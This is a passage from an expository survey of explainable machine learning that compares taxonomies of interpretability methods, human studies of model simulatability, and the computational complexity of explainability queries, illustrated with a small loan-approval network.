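Three methods each appear in two of the journal's tables, so its 77 entries cover 74 methods. The counts for networks exclude methods that work on any black box, such as LIME, although these also work on networks.

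The eight entries for explaining a whole network date from 1994 to 2012 and all use tabular data (records with a fixed set of features, such as loan applications). None was designed for deep networks, which Guidotti and colleagues label separately. The closest method is TreeView, which approximates a deep network with a decision tree, but the survey lists it under inspection. Researchers working on deep networks had mostly given up on a readable version of the whole model and were explaining single decisions or examining particular units and layers.

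The black-box column lists the type of model that each method's developers set out to explain, though the method may also work on other types. For example, Trepan's entry is "neural network", but Trepan only sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs, so it could build a tree from any black box. Guidotti and colleagues mark such methods, including pedagogical rule extraction, as "general".

Every transparent design has a dash in the black-box column. Of the ten in the journal article, seven learn rules, two select prototypes (typical examples for people to compare with a new case), and one builds a tree with a small additive model at each leaf. Eight of the ten work only on tabular data. Guidotti and colleagues explain that a developer has to convert images and text into vectors (lists of numbers) before a model can use them, and that the recognised interpretable models cannot be applied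 directly to such data. The transparent designs are therefore alternatives to a network mainly for tabular problems like lending, and are much less useful for recognising photographs.

The preprint's transparent class had two other entries, and both fitted it badly. One reconstructs images from a deep network's internal representation, and the other explains individual predictions of any black box. In the journal article, Guidotti and colleagues moved the first to inspection and the second to outcome explanation. The image reconstruction method was the only entry in the class that involved a deep network, and its black-box column also contained a dash.

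### Networks as things to be opened

This classification always treats a network as a black box for other methods to explain, although the formal definition of transparent box design doesn't require this. The definition only requires a learner to take training data and return a predictor that people can explain globally or locally. If a training procedure returned the nine numbers of the loan network, the network would be the predictor c and its two-rule policy would be a global explanation. The network would also meet the journal article's requirement of a symbolic interpretation, since people can describe each hidden unit in words.

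Guidotti and colleagues exclude neural networks from the interpretable models by convention. In the journal article, they give neural networks as their first example of a black box, and include rule-based classifiers and decision trees among their examples of interpretable predictors. These judgements apply to whole families of models, and neither version of the survey contains a test by which an individual network could qualify as interpretable.

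The convention has some justification. A survey of more than seventy methods has to group them somehow, and practically every network that people wanted to explain in 2018 was large. The models also work differently, because a decision tree tests the features it receives, while a network's hidden units compute new quantities that people must interpret before they can follow the rest of the network.

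But the journal article's remark about human-reasonable sizes weakens the convention, because it implies that a tree or a linear model can be too large to interpret. Guidotti and colleagues thus allow for uninterpretable models within the recognised families, but they do not ask whether models outside those families could be interpretable. The ICO's table of techniques has the same asymmetry.

### The restatement of 2023

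In *Benchmarking and survey of explanation methods for black box models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2023), three of whom co-wrote the earlier survey, equate its two main categories, design and reverse engineering, with intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability. They define an intrinsically explainable method as one that returns a decision whose reasons are directly accessible because the model is transparent. They also reorganize the field so that practitioners can start from the type of data they have and then choose the type of explanation they want.

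Bodria and colleagues define complexity as the effort a user needs to understand an explanation, and say that it can take account of the user's background and available time. This definition is closer to what people mean by interpretability than a count of rules or weights. Their benchmark tests properties such as fidelity, the stability of explanations for similar inputs, and the time a computer needs to produce an explanation, but it does not measure the user's effort. They say that they do not evaluate the explanations with people.

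Bodria and colleagues also describe fidelity less strictly than the 2018 survey. Guidotti and colleagues calculate it on test records, whereas Bodria and colleagues describe comparing a surrogate with the black box on the records used to train the surrogate. A surrogate can match the black box on those records by memorising them, so its score may overstate how well it matches on new cases.

The biggest change for neural networks is in their table of methods for tabular data. Of its 30 methods, six have the label "intrinsic", and a seventh, MAPLE, has both labels because it can explain another model or make predictions itself. One of the six is the neural additive model, which trains a separate neural network for each feature and adds up the networks' outputs. People can plot each network's output as a curve, and the curves together show everything the model does, even if nobody can interpret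 the weights that produce them.

A neural additive model could reproduce every decision of the loan network. One of its networks would output the applicant's income unchanged. The other would output the negative of the income required for the applicant's debt, which is the debt plus 0.25 for debts up to 0.5, and 1.5 times the debt above that. The model would approve the loan whenever the sum of the two outputs was positive. A loan officer could check any decision by reading the required income off a graph and comparing it with the applicant's income.

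The label still does not fit well with the rest of the classification. In their text, Bodria and colleagues describe neural additive models as tailored for explaining neural networks, which suggests a post-hoc tool, but a neural additive model makes its own predictions and has no other network to explain. They say the same of CoFrNets, whose units compute continued fractions of their inputs. A finite continued fraction of this kind is a rational function, meaning a ratio of two polynomials, and the 2018 journal article had already named rational functions as an example of an interpretable predictor.

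## Where the two taxonomies place the same system differently

Both surveys cover LIME, integrated gradients, class activation maps and several other methods, but knowing a method's class in one survey does little to predict its class in the other. The table below classifies eight systems under both schemes. The Guidotti et al. placements all come from the summary table or text of their preprint. In the last column, "type" means that Gilpin et al. classify this kind of method but do not name the system, and "inferred" means that the placement follows from their definitions but they do not state it.

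| System | Guidotti and colleagues | Gilpin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trepan, which builds a decision tree from a network's answers | Model explanation | Processing (type) |
| LIME, which fits a weighted sum to a model's answers near one input | Outcome explanation | Processing |
| Integrated gradients, which divides a network's output among its inputs | Inspection | Processing |
| Class activation maps, which show where in an image a network found evidence for a label | Outcome explanation | Processing |
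| An image captioner that uses attention to weight parts of the image for each word | Outcome explanation | Explanation-producing (type) |
| A network by Lei and colleagues that selects a few words of a text and decides from those | Outcome explanation | Explanation-producing (inferred) |
| Studies of what a single neuron responds to | Inspection | Representation (type) |
| A decision tree learned directly from data | Transparent box design | No class (inferred) |

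The two taxonomies come closest on single neurons. Under inspection, Guidotti et al. mention Radford's finding that one unit in a network trained on text could by itself classify sentiment about as well as strong methods for that task. Gilpin et al.'s taxonomy would place this finding under representation, because it concerns what the network contains. But inspection also includes plots of a model's output against its inputs, which show nothing about its internal representation.

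### Explanations of whole networks and of single decisions

Gilpin and colleagues put the first four systems in one class, while Guidotti and colleagues spread them over three. This is partly because Guidotti and colleagues separate explanations of a whole model, such as a Trepan tree, from explanations of a single decision, such as a LIME formula. Gilpin and colleagues class both as proxy models.

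The surveys disagree about how RxREN extracts rules from a network. Gilpin and colleagues list it with the pedagogical methods, which ignore a network's inner workings. Guidotti and colleagues mark pedagogical methods as "general" but leave RxREN unmarked, presumably because it begins by pruning the network's unimportant input units.

LIME and integrated gradients both give each input a number for one decision, so it is harder to see why they should be in different classes. Integrated gradients starts from a neutral input, moves gradually to the actual one, and adds up how much each input changes the output along the way. For the loan network, the neutral input could be an income and debt of zero, which gives a score of 0. The refused applicant has an income of 0.95 and a debt of 0.65. Between the neutral input and these values, income adds 1.9 to the score. The first 0.5 of debt subtracts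 two points per unit and the remaining 0.15 subtracts three, for a total of 1.45. The two contributions sum to 0.45, which is the applicant's score.

Integrated gradients looks like outcome explanation, but Guidotti and colleagues classify it as inspection. They could defend this by pointing to their formal definition, which requires outcome explanation to produce a local predictor that imitates the black box. Integrated gradients doesn't produce one, whereas LIME does. However, class activation maps don't produce one either, and Guidotti and colleagues still count them as outcome explanation.

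In practice, Guidotti and colleagues classify methods by the form of the result. Their preprint's table lists every method that produces a saliency mask under outcome explanation and every method that uses sensitivity analysis under inspection. The distinction is slight, since people usually display integrated gradients for an image as a heat map, which looks much like a mask. Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge the overlap in one case, where they describe a method by Baehrens and colleagues that highlights the features that most influenced a particular decision as "an inspection for outcome explanation".

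### Explanations that depend on a network's design

Class activation maps work only on networks that average each feature map in their last layer of features, then add up the averages using a separate set of weights for each label. Each feature map shows how strongly one feature appears in each part of the image.

Suppose an image has four parts, and the network has one map for fur, with values 4, 0, 0 and 0, and one for snow, with values 0, 2, 2 and 0. Both maps average 1. If the label "wolf" has a weight of 1 for fur and 0.5 for snow, its score is 1.5. Multiplying each map by its weight and adding the results gives the class activation map, with values 4, 1, 1 and 0, which also averages 1.5. The map accounts exactly for the network's last step, but it doesn't show how the network detected fur or snow.

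Class activation mapping requires particular final layers, so a developer whose network ends differently has to change those layers and retrain it. Guidotti et al. note this requirement but still place the method with those that explain a finished black box. Gilpin et al. define explanation-producing systems as having architectures that simplify the interpretation of their own behaviour. That definition fits a network redesigned for class activation maps fairly well, but Gilpin et al. list the method under processing, next to Grad-CAM, a later version that uses gradients instead of the label's weights and needs no redesign.

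The image captioner by Xu and colleagues fits the definition of outcome explanation even less well. One part of it extracts features from the image, and another writes the caption one word at a time. For each word, attention weights determine how much each area of the image contributes, and a picture of these weights serves as the explanation. In Guidotti and colleagues' formula for outcome explanation, a method f takes a black box b and returns a simpler predictor. They call the attention-based model f and the captioning network b, but these are the same system. The weights are already part of the calculation that produces each word, so no separate method is applied to the captioner after training.

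Lei and colleagues went further by using the explanation to restrict the network's input. Their system selects a rationale, a short and coherent piece of the text that must be enough on its own for the prediction. For a bad film review, it might select "dull and far too long". Guidotti and colleagues write that this approach makes rationales part of the black box's learning process, but they classify it as explaining a black box that already exists. Under Gilpin and colleagues' definition, the system would be explanation-producing, because Lei and colleagues designed and trained the network to reveal what it relies on.

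### What each scheme sorts by

In *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2023) distinguish the explanandum, the thing to be explained, from the explanator, the component that explains it. Gilpin et al. sort mainly by the explanandum, but their third class is for networks that act as their own explanator. Guidotti et al. sort first by the problem to be solved and then by the form of the explanator, such as a tree, a set of rules or a mask.

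"Built in" means different things in the two taxonomies. To get a built-in explanation, a developer following Guidotti et al. replaces the network with a transparent box, such as a decision tree, while one following Gilpin et al. keeps the network and redesigns it. A lender who asked for a model with built-in explanations could therefore receive a short list of rules from the first developer and an attention network from the second. The loan officer could check every decision against the rules. The attention network would show which parts of an application it had weighted most, but not how it turned them into a decision.

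Gilpin et al. call the survey by Guidotti et al. a meaningful contribution that is useful for exploring the design space of explanation methods. They describe their own classification as less finely divided because it examines what each approach can explain and how to evaluate it, instead of subdividing implementation techniques.

This comparison is accurate about the explanators in Guidotti and colleagues' survey but understates the survey's main division, which is by problem. It also understates how similar the two schemes are at the lower level. Gilpin and colleagues divide their processing class into linear proxies, decision trees, rules and salience maps, which are close to four of Guidotti and colleagues' explanators.

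Gilpin et al. also say that most of the methods in Guidotti et al.'s survey apply to neural networks. Only 19 of the 54 entries in the survey's preprint name a neural network as the black box. Another 12 work on any black box, and the statement is true only if they are included.

### Badly fitting entries

In the preprint, Guidotti and colleagues put two methods for studying black boxes in the transparent class. The first, by Mahendran and colleagues, reconstructs a photograph from a deep network's internal representation of it. It searches for an image whose representation nearly matches the original's, using a general model of natural images to keep the result looking like a photograph. Details that are missing or blurred in the reconstruction are those the representation has lost.

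In the preprint, Guidotti and colleagues concede that this task is mainly image reconstruction, not black box explanation. They include it because they regard the reconstructed image as a sort of artificial prototype, and prototypes are one form of explanation in their transparent class. But in the other prototype methods, the prototypes belong to a model that people can use instead of a network, while Mahendran and colleagues' image only helps people study a network that remains as opaque as before. In Gilpin and colleagues' scheme, the method would clearly belong under representation.

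The other entry is a method by Kononenko and colleagues, which the preprint itself describes as working on any black box. It uses coalitional game theory, which studies how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. The usual rule, the Shapley value, gives each input its average contribution over every order of adding the inputs.

A simplified version for the loan network could treat a missing input as zero. Adding income first raises the refused applicant's score from 0 to 1.9, while adding it after debt raises the score from −0.15 to 0.45, a gain of 0.6. The average for income is 1.25, and the same calculation for debt gives −0.8. Integrated gradients gave 1.9 for income and −1.45 for debt. Both methods divide the score of 0.45 between income and debt, but the preprint puts one under inspection and the other under transparent box design.

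In the preprint, Guidotti and colleagues make the opposite mistake with the generalized additive models of Lou and colleagues. These models give each feature its own curve and add up the results, like the neural additive models in the previous section. Guidotti and colleagues list them as a way to explain other models, including splines (smooth curves fitted in pieces), trees and groups of trees. But Lou and colleagues use splines and trees to draw the curves inside the additive model, which makes the predictions itself, so there is no separate black box.

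### Sorting by when interpretability comes in

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, classify additive models as model-based. They divide methods by the stage of a project at which interpretability comes in. Model-based methods restrict the form of a model during its construction, which can make its predictions less accurate. Post-hoc methods extract information from a trained model without changing its predictions.

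This split removes the main conflict over "built in". Decision trees and attention networks are model-based, and LIME, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and pictures of what neurons respond to are post hoc. Murdoch and colleagues do not classify the original class activation maps. The network redesigned to produce those maps should be model-based by their definitions, because the redesign constrains the model and may affect its accuracy.

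An additive model that predicts which pneumonia patients will die illustrates the value of building interpretability in. Researchers trained it on 14,199 patients and found, by reading its curves, that it associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Patients with asthma were actually at higher risk, but hospitals had treated them so aggressively that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have given these patients lower priority. The researchers could find the error by inspecting the model itself instead of a surrogate, which might have omitted it.

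The model-based class is broad enough to include both a list of seven if-then statements for predicting strokes and a self-driving system with attention. Murdoch and colleagues say that even people without technical training can quickly understand the list, but that attention gives only limited insight into a network's inner workings. A model-based method therefore doesn't guarantee a model that people can understand from its structure. Murdoch and colleagues partly address this by dividing the class into subgroups according to how people can understand the model.

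They say little about the two 2018 surveys. They cite Guidotti and colleagues as an example of overviews that strongly emphasise post-hoc interpretation of deep learning. The post-hoc emphasis fits, since 42 of the preprint's 54 entries are outside the transparent class, but only 10 of those 42 name a deep network as the black box. They cite Gilpin and colleagues on how to evaluate interpretations, but do not discuss that survey's three classes.

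### Reviews of taxonomies

Later taxonomies introduced new conflicts. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) covers eleven papers from 2019 to 2021, including one by four of the six researchers who wrote the Pisa survey. Some of the taxonomies sort methods by how they extract information, and others by the kind of result they give. A third group describes each method along several dimensions, such as whether it is local or global, and the rest mix these approaches.

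Speith found that even taxonomies with comparable categories classified some methods differently. One taxonomy grouped integrated gradients with methods that use gradients, and DeepLIFT, a similar method, with methods that make small changes to the input. Another grouped integrated gradients with the methods that change the input, and DeepLIFT with those that use the model's structure. Taxonomies also classified LIME as a surrogate model, as "explanation by simplification" and as a measure of feature importance. All three descriptions are correct, because LIME fits a simple surrogate model and uses its weights to measure each feature's importance.

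Speith therefore proposed classifying every method on several dimensions, including the stage at which it is applied, whether it is local or global, how it works and what it produces. A method can have more than one label on a dimension. LIME and integrated gradients would then share several labels, since both are local, post-hoc methods that measure feature relevance. Other labels would show that LIME also produces a surrogate and works on any model, whereas integrated gradients needs the model's gradients. The scheme would also help place class activation maps, because "architecture modification" is one of the labels for how a method works.

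But the proposal does not classify explanations by the part of the network they explain, which is the basis of Gilpin and colleagues' scheme. A picture that strongly activates one neuron could count as an example, and so could a training photograph that resembles the one a network has just classified. The labels would not show that the first explains a neuron and the second explains a decision.

Speith also objects to "transparent" as a name for models that people can understand. Someone with access to all the weights of a deep network could call it transparent, but would probably not understand it at all. Speith prefers "ante-hoc", which describes only the timing of the explanation.

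Schwalbe and Finzel reviewed more than 50 surveys and merged their concepts into a single taxonomy, which they used to classify more than 50 methods. They criticize most earlier taxonomies for being shallow, covering only a sub-field or providing just the chapter structure for a survey. The last criticism applies to Guidotti and colleagues, who give each problem its own section and most explanators their own subsection. This may be why some methods are oddly classified, since every paper had to go into some section. Schwalbe and Finzel also found that each of the five more detailed earlier discussions, including the one by Murdoch and colleagues, covered aspects that the others left out.

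Their definition of interpretable models covers techniques that learn more structured representations or let people trace causal relationships. A network with disentangled representations could meet the first criterion and so share a class with a decision tree, which neither Gilpin et al.'s taxonomy nor Guidotti et al.'s allows.

### Separating structure from scientific content

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses two axes. Interpretability concerns a model's structure, and explainability concerns whether people can connect that structure to what they know about the subject. Either property can be intrinsic or post hoc. The paper classes disentangled representations as intrinsic and LIME and class activation maps as post hoc, so it again doesn't account for the network redesign that class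 activation maps require.

The second axis separates two kinds of understanding that the 2018 surveys tend to combine. Astronomers describe how dark matter is distributed around galaxies with short formulas fitted to simulations. They know how each parameter changes the curve, so the formulas are interpretable, but they cannot say why the curve has that shape. Anyone can follow the loan network's rule that a heavily indebted applicant needs an income more than one and a half times the debt, but the network's weights don't show whether that ratio reflects anything about how people repay loans.

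The axes are not independent. Gambhir and colleagues argue that a model must be at least partly interpretable to be explainable, because people have to identify some part or behaviour of it before they can relate it to their knowledge. Gilpin and colleagues also held that explainable models are always interpretable, but the further condition they set was completeness rather than a connection to the subject. The physicists' scale of interpretability also depends on access, with proprietary models at the bottom, so even a three-line formula would score low until it was published.

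Gambhir and colleagues treat interpretability as a choice people make for a purpose, and one of their examples shows how a model's use can change its class. In distillation, researchers train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". If the student is a short formula, people can read it as a post-hoc explanation of the teacher. But physicists at the Large Hadron Collider also distil large networks to get models fast enough to select collisions as they happen. There the student itself is used to select the collisions, so a readable student is an intrinsically interpretable model, even though it was trained to imitate a black box.

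## Criteria that measure the effort of following a model

The 2018 taxonomies classify families of models and methods, so they cannot be used to determine whether a particular network is interpretable. One kind of test for a single model measures how much effort it takes to follow the model, either for a person working through it by hand or for a computer answering exact questions about it.

### Lipton's three levels

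Lipton describes transparency at the level of the whole model, its parts and the algorithm that trained it.

A model is simulatable if a person given its inputs and parameters can work through every calculation needed for the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In a medical decision tree, for example, one node might stand for all patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150.

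Algorithmic transparency concerns training. Researchers can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, even on data they have never seen. Lipton wrote in 2016 that they had no such guarantee for deep networks and did not understand why the training procedures worked so well. This level has little bearing on intrinsic interpretability, because it describes how a developer arrived at a model. A linear model with a million inputs has algorithmic transparency, but nobody could follow it. The hand-set loan network is easy to read even though it has no training algorithm.

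Linear models can also fail the test of decomposability. Their inputs may be anonymous, or so heavily processed that they no longer mean anything to people. Even when the inputs are clear, the meaning of a weight depends on which other inputs the model has. In Lipton's example of a flu-risk model, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also identify people who are old, very young or immunodeficient. If vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated, a model without that information may associate the vaccine with a higher risk of flu.

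### Counting the operations

Simulatability is the easiest level to quantify. The table counts each multiplication, addition, subtraction and comparison as one operation, which is assumed to take a person one second.

| Model | Numbers or tests in the model | Operations for one output | Time for one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loan network | 9 | 7 | 7 seconds |
| Linear model with 5 inputs | 6 | 11 | 11 seconds |
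| Decision tree with 20 tests on every path | About 1 million | 20 | 20 seconds |
| Network with 10 inputs and 20 hidden units | 241 | 461 | Under 8 minutes |
| Linear model with 10,000 inputs | 10,001 | 20,001 | Over 5 hours |
| ResNet | About 50 million | About 10 billion | About 317 years |

Lipton concedes that "reasonable" time is subjective, but argues that, given human limits, people could disagree about it by only a few orders of magnitude. ResNet takes almost a billion times as long as the five-input linear model, so any sensible limit would fall between the two. Both of the small networks would also meet a one-hour limit, while the larger linear model would not. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule systems or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable as families.

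The decision tree would pass this limit too, although reading all of it would take twelve days at one test a second. Lipton therefore suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on a model's total size and the other on the computation needed for one output. ResNet, unlike the tree, would take far longer to run than the 19 months or so needed to read out its parameters, because it applies the same weights at many positions in an image.

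### The levels applied to families of models

Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, turn Lipton's levels into a hierarchy in which every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. They add that a simulatable model must be self-contained enough for a person to reason about it as a whole, which is a stronger requirement than being able to step through its calculations. The network with 20 hidden units could be simulatable in Lipton's sense, but not in theirs if its units have no meaning that people can state.

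An ordinary deep network fails at the first two levels under either version, because it takes too long to work through and its units usually don't match features that people recognise. Whether it is algorithmically transparent depends on the definition. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to how a model generates its output, not to how it is trained. Its example is a model that finds the most similar past case and gives the new case the same label. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a model qualifies if the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. A network with published weights, such as Kimi K3, could arguably meet that condition, although it fails Lipton's.

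Researchers who want simulatable models still have to keep them small. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* caps the depth of its standard decision trees for this reason. It also tests one method that searches for the smallest adequate tree and another that searches for short formulas.

### Whether a readable model helps people

Lipton's definitions do not include a procedure for measuring whether people can simulate a model. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no set protocol exists. Its survey measured simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about how the formula behaves as one variable changes.

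Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran the largest study described here, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They argue that researchers can't measure interpretability directly; they can only change features of a model, such as its size, and measure what people are then able to do. They recruited 3,800 participants online for four experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance.

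Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model. The simplest version used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another version used eight features. For each version, some participants saw the formula and others saw only the predictions, which made four groups. A fifth group had no model. All participants saw all eight features of each apartment, and on ordinary apartments the two versions gave the same predictions after rounding to the nearest $100,000. Differences between the four groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

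The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After ten practice apartments, they saw twelve new ones. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at guessing the model's predictions, and those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind even those who saw no formula. Eight multiplications and eight additions or subtractions would have given them the exact answer, so the eight-feature model was simulatable by any criterion that counts operations. The negative weight for the total number of rooms may also have confused participants. It corrected for the overlap with other features such as bedrooms, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that participants may have taken it for a mistake.

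#### Following the model and catching its mistakes

Being able to predict the model didn't help people decide when to rely on it. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to copy it. People with the two-feature formula deviated from its predictions about as much as people with the eight-feature black box did. The researchers had chosen a sample large enough for at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a $50,000 difference. In the first experiment, people with the two-feature formula rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but this difference did not reappear in the second.

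The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a serious error. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and predicted about $1.5 million, which was far too high. People who could see a formula corrected this prediction less than people who could not. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

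Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw a formula were no worse than the others at correcting the model's errors. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but the difference was not significant among those who saw one. The fourth experiment also removed the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, so the effect cannot depend on people sticking to those guesses.

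These results come from members of the public using one linear model for a few minutes, and experts auditing a model may behave differently. The researchers found the bathroom problem by looking at the formula, and used it to design the unusual apartments. They say this would have been much harder with a black box. The model's readability therefore helped the researchers find its weaknesses, but did not help the participants who used it to price apartments.

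### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

Limits on the size of a rule model usually cap the number of rules and conditions. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested whether these are the features that make rules hard to use. They wrote sets of rules about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 150 people for each of six experiments, and 367 of the 900 passed the practice questions and met the other inclusion criteria.

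Participants answered three types of question, in which they predicted the system's recommendation, checked a recommendation against the rules, or judged whether changing one input would change whether a recommendation was correct. The table shows how much longer participants who answered correctly took with each addition to the rules. The first figure is for the food version and the second is for the medical version.

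| Addition to the rules | Extra seconds per question |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| One more term in each line's output | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| One more newly defined concept | 5.9 to 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 0.9 to 1.9, not significant |

A new concept added as much time as five or six extra lines. The effect of concepts was statistically significant in both versions, while the effects of lines and output terms were significant in only one after correction for the number of tests. Accuracy did not vary significantly with any of these additions, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed.

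The result may apply to neural networks, because a hidden unit is like a newly defined concept. A reader of the loan network has to learn what h1 means before using it to work out the score. Lage and colleagues also compared concepts that were named and defined on their own line with concepts written out in full wherever they applied. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the concepts were written out, even though the lines were longer. If the same holds for networks, people may find the loan network's two-rule policy faster to use than the network itself, since the rules refer only to income and debt. Nobody has shown this directly, because Lage and colleagues tested only rules they had written by hand.

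Participants took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to judge the effect of a changed input than to predict a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. The difference matters in lending because refused applicants usually want to know what would change the decision.

### Simulation tests since 2025

Recent studies mostly use "simulatability" to mean an easier test than Lipton's, in which participants receive an explanation and try to predict the model's output without working through its parameters. A network whose output nobody could calculate by hand can therefore score well if it comes with a helpful explanation, even a post-hoc one.

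In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants first classified 20 texts from each of two datasets without explanations, then saw explanations and predicted the model's answers. The researchers chose texts on which each method was right 80 to 90 per cent of the time, so a participant who ignored the explanations and gave the correct labels would match the model equally often. The first round helps to show how much of a participant's score comes from knowing the right answer.

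*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) deals with this problem in its scoring. Participants try to predict which bird species a vision model will choose, and they get credit for matching the model even when it is wrong. A separate score records whether they picked the true species. For the study's own model, participants' confidence on a four-option scale averaged 2.95 when their answers were correct and 2.32 when they were not, so they had some sense of when they were right.

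Studies with people are expensive, and some researchers have replaced the participants with language models. In *ConSim* (2025), a language model reads a description of the task and an explanation of a classifier, studies some of the classifier's predictions, and then predicts its output on new examples. The simulatability score is the accuracy of the language model's predictions. But a language model may score well by solving the task itself, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanations they are meant to test. Even without this problem, the score would not measure how much effort a person needs to follow the classifier.

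### Exact questions about a model

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, measure the effort a computer needs to answer set questions, which they call explainability queries. They consider models whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. For a model M and an input x, they define four queries:

- **Minimum change required:** can changing at most k of the inputs in x change the output?
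- **Minimum sufficient reason:** is there a set of at most k inputs whose values in x guarantee the output M(x), whatever the other inputs are?
- **Check sufficient reason:** does one particular set of inputs guarantee M(x) in this way?
- **Count completions:** if some inputs are fixed, how many combinations of the others give an output of 1?

An earlier section described a lender's rule that approves an applicant who meets at least three of five conditions. For an applicant who meets four, the decision changes if two of those four no longer hold, so the minimum change is two. Any three of the four guarantee approval, so the smallest sufficient reason has three inputs. If only two conditions are known, and the applicant meets both, seven of the eight possible combinations of the other three lead to approval.

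Barceló and colleagues compare three families of models. Free binary decision diagrams generalize decision trees by letting branches rejoin, and no path in them tests the same input twice. Perceptrons are weighted sums with a threshold, like the three-of-five rule. Multilayer perceptrons are networks with the same type of hidden units as the loan network. One family counts as more interpretable than another for a query if answering the query for its models falls in a lower complexity class.

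| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which computer scientists treat as manageable. A computer can quickly check a proof that the answer to an NP-complete query is yes, or that the answer to a coNP-complete query is no, but nobody knows a method that always answers either kind in polynomial time. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete queries are harder than both, and that #P-complete counting problems are harder still.

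#### Why no family wins on every query

Multilayer networks are never in a lower class than the other two families. They can represent any logical formula, because a hidden unit can compute the basic operations of logic. For instance, max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) equals 1 only when both inputs are 1. Problems that are hard for formulas are therefore also hard for networks.

Neither of the simpler families is better on every query. In a perceptron, each input contributes separately to the total, so a computer can rank the inputs by how much they support the decision and take them from the top to find both the minimum change and the smallest sufficient reason. Counting completions, however, requires counting the combinations of weights that reach the threshold, and no known fast method always gives the exact number.

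Counting the input combinations that lead to each answer is easy in a decision diagram, because a computer can start at the leaves and add them up. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is hard because different inputs matter on different branches. The number of sets of inputs to consider can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and no known method always avoids this growth.

Problems in the same complexity class can still differ in difficulty. Counting is in the same class for perceptrons and multilayer networks, but a computer can quickly approximate the count closely for any perceptron, and compute it exactly if the weights are small whole numbers. Under standard assumptions, no computer can quickly do either for multilayer networks in general.

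Barceló and colleagues also compared shallow and deep networks. With some limits on the precision of the weights, and under another unproved assumption, they show that the minimum-change query is easier for networks with 6 layers than for those with 36.

Later work has found more hard questions about models usually considered interpretable. *ExplAIner* (2026) presents a language for querying classifiers. It proves that, under a standard assumption about complexity classes, no algorithm can always answer one such query about a decision tree in polynomial time, even with instant answers to NP problems. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) studies ensembles, which combine the outputs of several smaller models. Four of its five queries become tractable when the ensemble contains only a few decision trees, but limiting the number of linear models does not make the queries easier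 in the same way.

### Questions about the whole model

The queries above mostly concern a single decision. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, add versions that cover every possible input. A global sufficient reason is a set of input features that always determines the output, whatever values those features take. They also define a feature as redundant if it does not belong to any minimal sufficient reason, meaning one from which no feature can be removed without making it insufficient. An auditor might test for redundancy to check whether a lending model ever takes an applicant's sex into account.

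| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient reason, one decision | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason, whole model | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Redundant input, one decision | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Redundant input, whole model | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

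Π₂ᵖ is the counterpart of Σ₂ᵖ, as coNP is of NP.

For decision diagrams and multilayer networks, both queries are easier for the whole model than for one decision. A single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, but a model has only one minimal global sufficient reason, the set of all inputs that can affect the output. To find it, a computer can remove the inputs one at a time, in any order, and restore an input only if the rest no longer determine every output. Each check is hard for a multilayer network, but software for verifying networks can attempt it.

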